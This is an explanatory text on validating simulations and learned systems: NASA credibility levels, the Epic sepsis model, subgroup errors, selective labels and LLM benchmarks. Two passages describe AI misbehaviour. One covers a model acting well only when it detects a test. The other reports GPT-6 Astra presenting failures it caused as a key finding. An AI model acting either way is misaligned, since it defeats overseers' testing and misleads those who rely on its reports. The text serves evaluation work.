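Conceptual validation comes before anyone builds the model. The designers and their customer review whether the design represents the real system well enough for the intended use. A reviewer of the hospital model should notice that a straight line gives a finite time even for twelve patients an hour, although the real queue would keep growing for as long as patients arrived at that rate. A line may still be a fair approximation for five to seven patients an hour, so the reviewers could accept it for that use and record the assumption that the department has spare capacity.

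Next, the team chooses a referent, which is what it will compare the results with. NASA grades validation from 0 to 4, partly by how close the referent is to the real system. Level 1 needs only a sound concept. Level 2 also requires the results to match a similar system well. Level 3 requires a good match with the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 requires one with the real system in operation, across its full range. A model of a one-off spacecraft therefore can't reach level 4 before the spacecraft's first mission. The handbook's example of level 4 is a model of the current from the International Space Station's solar arrays when other parts of the station shade them. It used a simplified station shape and the assumption that little light reflected off nearby hardware, but its predictions agreed well with measurements from orbit.

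A more detailed simulation can also serve as the referent. Agreement then shows that the simpler model reproduces the more detailed one, including any errors it contains.

Measurements can also be wrong. NASA points out that the instruments on a working system are usually there to keep it safe and may not suit validation. A temperature sensor may be too close to a source of heat, or a slow pressure gauge may miss a brief spike. In the hospital, the clock might start when a clerk registers the patient rather than when the patient joins the line. The most dangerous case is a wrong model that agrees with wrong data, because nobody has a reason to look for either mistake. To prevent this, NASA recommends that modellers and experimenters learn each other's methods thoroughly but exchange no results until each side has verified its own.

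### Comparing results with data held back from tuning

Tuning means adjusting a model's parameters until its results fit some data. The hospital's modellers tune their line to data from weeks with 5, 6 and 7 arrivals an hour, when patients spent an average of 12, 15 and 20 minutes in the department. The best-fitting line, *T* = 4*a* − 8.33, is within 40 seconds of each average.

The line's close fit to the points used for tuning is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team chose the line to fit them. A curve with three adjustable parameters could pass through all three points exactly, whatever the true relationship was. In larger models, errors in two parameters can cancel out under the conditions used for tuning but not under others. NASA notes that a flight simulation might need hundreds of adjustments, and that a change that improves the match in one scenario can spoil it in another.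 It advises tuning on part of the data and testing on the rest.

The hospital team has held back weeks with 5.5, 6.5 and 8 arrivals an hour. To judge the results it needs a validation metric, a measure of disagreement that allows for error in the measurements. The difference between the simulated and measured averages, *E*, mixes the model's own error with errors in the data. Suppose the measured times have a standard error of 1.5 minutes. The count of arrivals is also uncertain by 0.2 an hour, which the line turns into 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 minutes. If the two errors are independent, they combine to

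*u* = √(1.5² + 0.8²) = 1.7 minutes.

(A full calculation would also include the numerical error estimated by solution verification, but that error is negligible for a straight line.) The model's own error then probably lies within *E* ± 2*u*. The team agreed in advance, as NASA advises, to tolerate errors of up to 5 minutes either way.

| Arrivals per hour | Measured (min) | Model (min) | *E* | Plausible model error | Within ±5? |
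|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 13.3 | 13.7 | +0.4 | −3.0 to +3.8 | Yes |
| 6.5 | 17.1 | 17.7 | +0.6 | −2.8 to +4.0 | Yes |
| 8 | 30.0 | 23.7 | −6.3 | −9.7 to −2.9 | No |

NASA's looser minimum requirement is that the uncertainty interval around the model's result overlap the interval around the measurement. The handbook adds that statistical tests, such as a t-test of whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, are more reliable than looking for overlap on a graph. But both kinds of check get easier to pass as the measurements get less precise. If the standard error had been 4 minutes, the plausible error at 8 arrivals would have run from −14.5 to +1.8 minutes, and the model would have been judged to agree with the data because that range includes zero. Requiring the whole range to fall within the tolerance avoids this problem, because noisier data widen the range and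 make the test harder to pass.

The last step is to record the domain of validation, which here is 5.5 to 6.5 arrivals an hour. This is narrower than the range of the tuning data. A single successful comparison would have given only what NASA calls "point validation". If a model has several inputs, the domain also depends on which combinations the team has tested. Tests on busy days with full staff and quiet days with few staff don't cover a busy day with few staff. Each output can also have its own domain, so a model that gets the average time right may be useless for predicting the longest waits.

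### What repeated runs leave out

A year later, the hospital considers closing another clinic and sending its patients to this department. Arrivals are forecast to rise to about 9 an hour, with any value from 8.5 to 9.5 equally likely. Management will go ahead if the average time stays below 45 minutes.

Analysts usually carry such input uncertainty through to the result by Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a random value for each uncertain input, run the model, record the result and repeat many times. For the hospital, the results average 27.7 minutes and range from 25.7 to 29.7, all below the 45-minute limit. In the real department, however, the average time would rise from 40 minutes at 8.5 arrivals an hour to 120 minutes at 9.5, and would exceed the limit over five-sixths of the forecast range.

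More runs would not reveal the problem. If σ is the spread of the runs and *b* is the gap between the model's average and the true one, the expected squared error of an average over *n* runs is

σ² / *n* + *b*².

Here σ is about 1.15 minutes and *b* about 38. A hundred runs reduce the first term to 0.013, but the second stays above 1,400 no matter how many runs the analysts add. The range of 26 to 30 minutes correctly describes only how much the result varies with arrivals if the line is right.

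The two terms correspond only partly to different kinds of uncertainty. Engineers call variation in the world itself aleatory uncertainty, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic. Day-to-day changes in arrivals are aleatory, but not knowing the shape of the curve, or how many patients the closed clinic would send, is epistemic. NASA urges caution about labeling an uncertainty aleatory, partly because aleatory uncertainty is usually easier to calculate with. A wrong label can also lead a manager to accept an uncertainty that a little more study would have reduced.

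Monte Carlo results also depend on how analysts draw the inputs. On icy days, for example, more patients may arrive and their examinations may take longer. If analysts drew arrivals and examination times independently, the simulation would produce too few days when both are high. Small samples cause a similar problem because they tend to understate variation. NASA gives the example of a driver who times a journey on a few sunny days and so misses the effect of rain.

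Running the same model more times does not help estimate the error in its form. The analysts could build a second model on different assumptions and see how far the two disagree, or extrapolate from the 6-minute error at 8 arrivals, but neither method gives a dependable estimate of the error at 9. NASA advises people using a model outside its domain to extend that domain by further testing at every opportunity. The hospital could do this by sending the department extra patients for a trial week.

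### What the decision maker should receive

NASA lists five items that should reach the person who decides. For the hospital's question they might look like this.

| Item | Entry for 9 arrivals an hour |
|---|---|
| Best estimate | 28 minutes on average |
| Uncertainty | 26 to 30 minutes from the forecast of arrivals. No figure for the error from assuming a straight line, which is probably much larger |
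| Credibility assessments | Validation: level 2 for the original use, because the held-back data cover only half the planned range. Fit to the new use: level 0, because the department would no longer have capacity to spare |
| Caveats | Arrivals exceed the validated maximum of 6.5 an hour by 2.5, or 38%. At 8 an hour the model was about 6 minutes too low |
| Risks of accepting the result | Patients may wait far beyond the 45-minute limit, after the other clinic has closed |

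The caveat about arrivals follows a rule that analysts must either keep within the permitted uses and the domains of verification and validation or attach a warning to the results. The warning must give the type of limit exceeded, by how much, and the probable effect on the results. With Crater, readers would have seen next to the conclusion that the debris was hundreds of times larger than in the test data. Analysts must also warn about problems such as missed acceptance criteria, violated assumptions and error messages, and estimate their effect at least roughly. If they lack the records to show that no such problem occurred, they must warn about that too.

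Analysts can give a quantitative estimate of uncertainty, give a qualitative description, or state clearly that they have neither. A full quantitative estimate has an interval and a level of confidence. A qualitative one may just be "large", but analysts still have to justify it, for instance with an expert's reasoning or a comparison with a similar problem. They must also explain how they arrived at the estimate. A team can report that it has no estimate without having studied the uncertainty at all, but the statement still keeps readers from mistaking a bare number for an exact one, and a manager who reads "no estimate available" knows what to ask for next.

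NASA also recommends, but does not require, that reports include dissenting technical opinions about whether the results are credible. A recommendation seems too weak for decisions where lives are at stake, because a dissenting engineer may be the only person who has noticed that an assumption no longer holds.

A project should apply these practices more strictly when a wrong decision would have worse consequences and when the simulation has more influence over the decision. The influence is "controlling", the highest of five grades, when the decision maker has no other information. Under NASA's sample matrix, if a mistake could kill someone, the full standard applies even at the middle grade, where the decision also relies on other evidence such as tests of a similar system.

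### Do credibility levels measure accuracy?

One can object that the levels grade the work behind a simulation and not the error in its predictions. Each of the eleven factors gets a level from 0 to 4. Five factors concern development, including the origin of the data and the quality of verification, and six concern the particular use. A team could earn top marks for technical review and record-keeping with a model that predicts badly, and a careless team's model could predict well by luck. Even the validation level depends on what the project counts as a favourable comparison, so a tolerance of 50 minutes could produce the same score as a tolerance of 5.

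NASA acknowledges that nobody can assess a simulation's credibility directly. Its standard sets no minimum levels, so a project can comply by honestly reporting scores of zero.

The standard is meant to reduce the risk in decisions that rely on simulations, largely by making sure that decision makers hear about the simulations' weaknesses. The levels supplement the uncertainty estimate. They matter most before a first mission, when there are no in-flight errors to measure and the quality of the work is one of the few things a manager can examine. A level of zero is also useful, because it shows that nobody has produced adequate evidence on that point.

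This is a good defence as long as the manager sees the levels and the error estimates together. A chart of levels alone could easily mislead. NASA's sample formats include radar plots, which join the scores into a single shape, and a reader may well take a big shape for a good simulation. NASA advises against combining the factors because an average would hide a low score, such as the zero in the hospital example that should stop the decision. To find out whether simulations with higher levels predict better, somebody would have to score many simulations and then check how their predictions turned out.

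### Learned surrogates and digital twins

The 2026 revision aligns the handbook with the 2024 standard and adds guidance on AI models, advice on approving departures from the standard, and an appendix on statements of use. These statements distinguish between the use the designers intended, the uses that testing supported, and the use now proposed. The hospital's management proposed a use that neither the designers nor the tests had covered.

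The guidance on AI applies to models including learned surrogates, which are fast statistical models that developers train on the inputs and outputs of a slower simulation. NASA warns that a surrogate has all the assumptions and limitations of that simulation, plus its own. For example, a neural network that reproduces the hospital's straight line to within 0.1 minutes would still be off by about 32 minutes when checked against the real department at 9 arrivals an hour.

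NASA therefore wants developers to evaluate AI models on data independent of the training data. Developers should also show that they had enough data to fit the model's parameters and that the data include abnormal conditions. They should check for coincidental patterns in the data, and for data so clean that the model can't handle noisy real inputs. These checks may be impossible for a model from an outside supplier. Even "open" models, which users can inspect, often come without their training data. The comparison with the parent simulation should be repeated whenever the simulation changes or the model is retrained.

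Digital twins change even more often. The National Academies, in *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), define a digital twin as a virtual model of a particular system that takes in data from that system, makes predictions and informs decisions about it. For example, the twin of an aircraft engine may update after each flight and inform decisions about when to service the engine. The engine wears, mechanics replace sensors, developers revise the model and managers use it to answer new questions. Any of these changes can undermine an earlier validation.

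The National Academies conclude that digital twins need continual validation, and that traditional simulation practice does not cover all the problems this raises. Under NASA's procedure, a team releases a fixed version of a model, then evaluates and authorises each later change. No review board can do that for a twin that updates every few seconds. The National Academies suggest that automated checks may help, but list continual validation among the areas that still need research. They also found a lack of standards for reporting validation and uncertainty when engineers use AI.

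A simple automated check is to store each forecast before the new reading arrives, then compare the two before using the reading to update the twin. This check doesn't work when people act on a forecast and change the outcome. If mechanics replace a part because the twin predicted that it would fail within 50 flying hours, they can't find out whether it would have, though examining the old part for wear can recover some of the evidence. A steady flow of data also doesn't guarantee an accurate twin, because some errors in a model's form may remain however much data it receives.

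### Simulating people and conflict

Simulations of human behaviour are even harder to validate, because good referents are scarce. A tax simulation tuned on past behaviour may fail because people change what they do in response to a new tax. For an international crisis, there may be no comparable past event.

Even when comparable historical cases exist, each has only one outcome. Suppose one simulation gives crises of a certain kind a 30% chance of turning into war, and another gives 10%. Historians find ten such crises, which is an optimistic number, and one led to war. If the true chance were 30%, there would still be about a 15% chance of seeing at most one war in ten crises. The record fits the lower figure better but doesn't rule out the higher one, although the two might justify very different policies.

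Planners can instead compare a simulation with war games, in which people play the governments. A match shows that the simulation reproduces what players do in a game, but ministers in a real crisis may not act like players. Similarly, a surrogate can match its parent model even if the parent doesn't match reality. The result also depends on who plays, so one game with one set of players is a very small sample. The National Academies note that the people involved can be a critical source of variation in predictions, especially when the decision makers differ.

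Language models can now replace the players, which makes it practical to run the same crisis thousands of times. As with the hospital's line, repeated runs show how much the simulation's results vary, not how close they are to reality. If the model is more likely to escalate than real governments are, a thousand runs will give a precise estimate of the model's escalation rate, but that rate will be too high for real governments.

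History is also a poor referent for simulations that use language models. A model trained on many accounts of the Cuban missile crisis may reproduce the outcome from those accounts, so the crisis is not held-back data. If the developer hasn't published the training data, analysts can't establish which cases it includes. They can use events from after the model's training ended, but there will be few of them, and a new version of the model may have been trained on accounts of those too.

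Analysts can run metamorphic tests without a referent. For example, they can reword the briefing or reorder the players' options, which shouldn't affect the rate of escalation. If the rate jumps from 10% to 40%, neither figure is fit to use as a forecast. Passing a metamorphic test doesn't show that the figure is right.

A crisis simulation with a sound concept but no data to compare it with would reach level 1 on NASA's scale, which was written with engineering in mind. A good match with human war games might bring it to level 2. Such a simulation can still be useful for finding possibilities that planners have missed. If a simulated opponent cuts a supply route on which the whole plan depends, the planners can check the maps and stocks without trusting the simulation, but they can't check a claim that the opponent would do this in 30% of cases. The right uncertainty entry for such a figure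 is usually NASA's third option, a statement that no estimate is available.

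## Validating a learned system

Developers of a learned system usually have a large stock of past cases with known outcomes, which the crisis simulation lacked. But they have no written equations for a reviewer to question, so nearly all the evidence has to come from comparing outputs with outcomes. They can do this on data held back from training, then on data from another place or period, then on live cases while nobody acts on the outputs, and finally in actual use. Each step costs more than the one before and can expose faults that the earlier ones miss.

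### From held-out data to a live trial

Testing a learned system on held-out data follows the same principle as testing the hospital's queue model on weeks kept back from tuning. With X-rays, the developer has to split the data by patient, because two images of the same person are so alike that memorising one helps the system classify the other.

Held-out cases still come from the same hospital, machines and record-keeping habits as the training cases. Suppose the portable scanner that staff take to the sickest patients prints a small mark in the corner of each image. A network can learn to predict severe illness from the mark, and it will do well on the held-out images because they have the mark too. Testing the network at a hospital with different scanners, which researchers call external validation, would expose the problem.

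Patients also differ between hospitals. The National Academies point out that learned systems tend to reach a low overall error rate by making more mistakes on rare cases, so their error rate rises where those cases are common. This often happens when a hospital that treats many veterans or rural patients adopts an imaging system trained at a university hospital. It is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was built and tested on and the cases it is now used on. Testing on later data from the original hospital can reveal changes over time, but not differences between hospitals.

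Past records are also tidier than live data. A record may list a blood result at the time a nurse drew the sample, although the laboratory reported it three hours later. A system tested on that record then appears to predict early because it uses information that nobody had yet. In silent running, the system receives live data alongside current practice, so it has only the information available at the time, and staff don't see its outputs. The hospital also learns how many alerts each shift would get, and whether they would come before or after the doctors noticed the problem.

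Only a live trial can show whether the system's outputs change what people do and whether patients benefit. An accurate warning is useless if it comes too late to treat the patient, or if the nurse has stopped reading warnings. The best design randomly assigns the system to some wards or patients and not others, so the hospital can compare outcomes with and without it.

Setting targets in advance helps at any of these steps. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency-department alert with a target of catching 80% of cases while falsely flagging about 7.2% of other patients. The alert caught 76% of cases and raised fewer false alarms than the target allowed. The hospital had reason to be careful about false alarms, because it had overestimated the performance of an earlier tool and clinicians had disengaged after an initial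 roll-out produced too many of them.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a deployed model on outside validation also involves sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis plays a part in a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment is key to survival, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, offered hospitals a model that predicts sepsis from those records. The first version was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted items such as age, laboratory results and medication and converts the total into a probability.

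Epic reported an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. They used a definition of sepsis closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the AUC as 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients developed sepsis, so clinicians would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model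 is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

Epic disputed the findings, saying the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital needs to do before deployment. That objection has some merit for the alert figures, which depend on the score at which the hospital chooses to raise an alert. It has less merit for the AUC, because moving that threshold trades missed cases against false alarms but leaves the AUC unchanged, so raising the AUC would have required changing the model itself.

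The researchers changed the definition and the choice of scores as well as the hospital, so the drop can't be attributed to the change of hospital alone. The choice of scores may matter a great deal. In 2024 a Michigan team suspected that some of the data behind the model's scores reflected the clinicians' own suspicions. For example, a doctor who orders a blood culture is usually already thinking about infection. A model can get a good AUC from such orders without alerting doctors to any infection they don't already suspect.

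Later work confirmed that the model's performance varies between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more patients with cancer. By October 2022 Epic had revised the model. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported from company documents that Epic had adopted a more commonly accepted definition of when sepsis begins and now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use.

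The second version appears to perform better, judging by AUC. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. It also reports large differences between institutions and many alerts, a low share of which were correct, and it recommends that each hospital run its own validation.

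Even one hospital can get two very different performance results from the same predictions. The model updates its prediction during a patient's stay, so an analyst can count each stay once or count every prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluated the model's second version both ways. By stay, the AUC was 0.86 and 14.5% of alerts were correct. By prediction, the AUC was 0.62 and about 4% of alerts were correct, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. If nurses get a new alert each time the model's score is high, the lower figures are closer to what they will experience.

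### The figures an overseer should ask for

An overseer can't tell from an AUC how seriously to take an alert. For that they need four counts, which they can roughly reconstruct from the published results for the first version. If "nearly one in five" means 18%, 1,000 patients at Michigan would divide like this.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 158 | 180 |
| No alert | 44 | 776 | 820 |
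| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The sensitivity, or share of sepsis cases that the model catches, is 22 / 66 = 33%. The positive predictive value, or share of alerts that are correct, is 22 / 180 = 12%. A patient without an alert still has a 44 / 820 = 5.4% chance of sepsis, against 6.6% for all patients, so the absence of an alert should barely reassure a doctor. Overall accuracy is the least useful figure, because the model classifies 798 of the 1,000 patients correctly (80%), while a model that never raised an alert would classify 934 correctly (93%).

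The positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If only 20 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, and the model caught the same share of them and falsely flagged the same share of the others, fewer than 4% of its alerts would be correct. An overseer therefore needs figures from a place with a similar rate of sepsis, along with the dates they cover, the definition of the outcome and a margin of error.

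Rare failures need a different calculation. The specification for the nuclear site's gate allowed it to admit at most 1 impostor in 10,000. Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts to get in and the gate refuses them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*).

The probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent attempts, about e^(−*pn*) for a small failure rate *p*, falls to 5% when *pn* = ln 20, or about 3. Any failure rate above 3/*n* would therefore have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so statisticians take 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound when there are no failures. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. If there is one failure, such as a gate admitting an impostor, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n* and they need about 47,000 attempts.

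The site also has to buy a gate that performs much better than the site's limit requires. A gate that admits exactly 1 impostor in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of admitting none in 30,000 attempts, and one that admits 1 in 100,000 still fails the test about a quarter of the time.

Such claims most often go wrong by treating attempts as independent when they aren't. Thirty volunteers who each try a thousand times don't provide 30,000 independent attempts, because the gate may refuse the same face for the same reason every time. If the engineers retrain the network after a failure, they have a new system and the count restarts at zero. They can't simply rerun the old attempts, because they have used those to improve the system. The bound covers only the kinds of attempt that the testers made, so if nobody held up a photograph, it doesn't apply to attempts with photographs.

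### How an average hides a weak subgroup

Suppose an imaging system misreads 2% of scans from most patients but 22% of scans from patients with an old injury to the same organ. At the hospital that tested it, the second group makes up 5% of patients, so the overall error rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 22% = 3%.

At a veterans' hospital where 60% of patients have such injuries, the same system misreads 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 22% = 14% of scans. Even at the first hospital, a doctor who relied on the 3% figure would greatly underestimate the chance of a misreading for a patient with an old injury, which is 22%.

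The remedy is to report results by subgroup, but small groups give weak evidence. A test set of 1,000 patients contains only about 50 with the injury. If the system had read all 50 scans correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for them would still be 3/50, or 6%. Developers may have to collect extra cases from small groups.

Testing many groups can produce false alarms. If an analyst tests 20 groups and each independently has a 5% chance of looking weak by luck, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will. The analyst should therefore choose the groups in advance, starting with those where there is a specific reason to expect trouble, such as an unusual scanner or an earlier operation. If an unplanned group looks weak, the analyst should collect more data on it before drawing a conclusion.

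### Outcomes that nobody observes

Often the decision itself determines whether anyone finds out the right answer. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The examples so far have left it out by assuming that somebody finds out the right answer for every case.

Suppose a bank lends to 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default. The default rate among borrowers is 5%. Among all applicants it could be anywhere from 3%, if everyone the bank refused would have repaid, to 43%, if none would. A developer then offers a new model that would approve some of the people the bank refused. The bank's records can't show whether these people would have repaid, and they are the people about whom the model and the bank's old method disagree. Testing the model on a large held-out set of past borrowers doesn't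 help, because that set also excludes everyone the bank refused.

The most direct remedy is to lend to a random sample of the people the bank would have refused. If it lends to 50 of the 400 and 15 default, the estimated default rate for the whole group is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 44%. The interval is wide and the bank loses money on the defaults, but no analysis of the old borrowers could have produced this estimate. If applicants are assigned to loan officers at random and some officers are more lenient, the bank can use a cheaper method. The lenient officers' extra borrowers provide some information about people whom stricter officers would have refused, but none about people whom every officer refuses. Some banks could also find out whether a refused applicant borrowed elsewhere and repaid.

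The same problems occur outside lending. If doctors take a tissue sample only when a scan looks suspicious, they may never discover the cancers that both they and the software missed. Treatment can also distort the record, because a patient who gets antibiotics early may never develop sepsis, which makes a correct warning look false. At the nuclear site, an employee whom the gate wrongly refuses will complain to the guard, but an impostor whom it admits won't. The guard's log would contain only wrongful refusals, however many impostors the gate had admitted, so the site needs to test the gate with staged attempts.

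### Equally accurate models that disagree

A model can pass all these tests and still give an answer about one person that an equally good model would reverse. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, from a field experiment with admissions officers at a selective US university. They built two models to predict which applicants the university would admit, using the same features and method but slightly different historical data. The two performed about equally well overall, yet put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Some of those differences must be trivial, since a tiny change in score can move an applicant across a nearby boundary, but an officer who sees only a number from 1 to 10 can't tell which.

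Suppose two models each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases and get 900 right, and both are wrong on the same 40. Each is then wrong alone on 60, so they disagree on 120 cases. Each model is right on exactly half of those 120, although its overall accuracy is 90%. On the 880 cases where they agree, they are right about 95% of the time.

A validation score can justify using a model across many cases without showing that its output is right in any particular one. For a person among the 120, the result depends on a choice the developer might have made by accident, such as which year's data to leave out. An overseer should ask whether the developer trained alternative models of similar accuracy and how often their answers differed. Knowing whether they differ on the case at hand would be even more useful, because it would help estimate the uncertainty of that single output. Agreement between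 the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models trained on similar data tend to share mistakes, like the 40 errors here.

### Language models and agents

Even a held-out test is hard to arrange for language models, because the questions in a public benchmark, and often the answers, may be in the training text. A high score on such a contaminated benchmark may partly reflect memory. The research group Epoch AI faced this problem when it tested models on Slay the Spire, a strategy game released nearly a decade ago. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the researchers therefore added the sequel, released this year. At the hardest setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but prior knowledge of the old game can't explain all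 of the model's success.

Benchmarks also have ordinary faults, such as errors in their answer keys. Epoch AI recently reviewed eight benchmarks and graded one as verified and three as flawed. It could not reach a verdict on the other four for lack of published information.

Small changes in wording can also change a model's answer. Suppose a tester puts 100 questions to a model in five wordings each, and the model scores 80% on each set of wordings. It may get the same 80 questions right every time, or it may get each question right in four wordings out of five. In the first case, the overseer needs to find out which topics the model fails on. In the second, any answer might have been different with another phrasing, so asking again in different words would be a useful check. The tester should report how many questions the model answers correctly in all five wordings, along with the average.

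A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the conditions of an official emissions test and cut pollution fully only then. Its engineers did this on purpose, but a language model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, if its training favoured good behaviour in situations that looked like tests. Invented company names, an empty mailbox or a suspiciously convenient temptation could all reveal a test. If the model did this, 30,000 trials without a failure would bound its failure rate only in tests, not in real use. Testers can build test cases from real records, then check how realistic they are by mixing them with real cases and seeing whether the model can tell them apart. They can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with a sample of its behaviour in real use.

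Agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, can also accumulate errors. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. To complete 90% of such tasks, the agent could fail only about once in 950 steps. If it instead repairs four out of five of its errors, its effective failure rate falls to 0.2% per step and it completes 82% of the tasks. Errors may also cluster. If 1 task in 100 fails at every step and the rest go perfectly, 99% of steps and 99% of tasks succeed. An overseer therefore needs results for whole tasks of realistic length, because the success rate per step is not enough to calculate the success rate per task.

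Average scores that include partial credit can mislead in the same way. EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026) reports on a 36-task sales benchmark from the company Rox. Most leading models averaged about 85% to 91%, but the best systems fully completed only about 30% of the tasks. Someone who plans to send the output to a customer unchecked needs the full-completion rate.

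Silent running is also harder with agents. A diagnosis can be recorded without anyone using it, but an agent's next step depends on what its last one did. A company can have the agent propose each action while an employee does the work. Once the agent proposes a different email from the one the employee sends, though, nobody can observe how the customer would have answered the agent's version. Running the agent in a realistic copy of the company's systems lets the test continue past that point, but the replies come from a simulation that itself needs validation.

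### Models that top an index but fall short at work

Epoch AI publishes an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. It has also tested models on its own work, where a model that scores high on the index can still fall short. In November, Hong tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

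In an earlier round in October, Epoch gave each model 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and planning research. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task, with no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest. Their work met an average of 65% of the items on the grading list, but Epoch would still have rejected or revised it (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

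In that round, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A manager who read only the conclusion would have had no reason to suspect the output limit.

Averages from such a small test have a wide margin of error. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, a score of 0% instead of 80% on one task lowers the average by about 7 points. Graders also have to use judgement on open-ended work.

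A model can top an index and still fall short at a particular job, because the index averages over abilities that the job may need in quite different proportions. Jaeho Lee shows this for two slightly older models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index by 166 to 164 but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167. Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and Epoch's models did worst where the work called for judgement.

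Epoch's own test also doesn't settle which model is better in general. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law, but judged it bad at software engineering. A law firm could reasonably use any of these rankings to shortlist models. To validate a model for its intended use, the firm would have to run the shortlisted models on its own documents, under its own working conditions, and have its own lawyers grade the results.

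Validation may support using a model for only one narrow job. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. When Epoch gave the same model many examples of the house style and asked it to design a more ambitious graphic, the result was too cluttered to use.

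## Estimating how uncertain each output is

Validation measures how often a system errs across many cases. A doctor using software to assess a photograph of a patient's skin also wants to know how likely the software is to be wrong about that photograph. Several methods estimate this likelihood, but the estimates can be wrong too, so developers have to check them against outcomes, just as they check the system's answers.

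### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Uncertainty in an output is partly aleatory (from variation in the world) and partly epistemic (from lack of knowledge, and so reducible). Suppose software that examines skin photographs gives a 50% chance of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If it was trained on thousands of very similar photographs, half of which showed melanoma, more photographs won't help, and the doctor should take a tissue sample. But if its training data included hardly any photographs like this one, the 50% is close to a guess.

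Whether uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which people usually treat as aleatory even though someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance. Similarly, uncertainty about how two identical-looking growths differ is aleatory for a model that receives only photographs, but epistemic for one that can also use a tissue sample. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) therefore defines aleatory uncertainty as randomness that modellers treat as irreducible within their chosen framework.

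Some reducible uncertainty can be reduced only with a different kind of data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some non-aleatory uncertainty persists however much of the usual data arrives, but disappears after a single observation of a different kind. A bank's uncertainty about the applicants it refuses is similar, since it has to lend to some of them to find out whether they would repay.

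Researchers also disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a case where only two models remain possible and each predicts a different answer with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by how much the models disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many remain possible. A note on what further evidence could settle the case would help an overseer more than either measurement.

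### Calibration and what it leaves out

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Formally, for every probability *b* that it states,

P(correct | stated probability = *b*) = *b*.

Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, illustrate calibration with a weather service that gives a 70% to 80% chance of rain on 50 days in a year. The forecasts are about right if it rains on 38 of those days, but unreliable if it rains on only 20.

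The most common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Analysts sort the outputs into groups by stated probability, take the gap between average stated probability and observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) · |average stated probability in group *b* − observed frequency in group *b*|.

Suppose a system gives 100 answers. It states 90% confidence for 60 of them and gets 48 right, which is 80%. It states 60% confidence for the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

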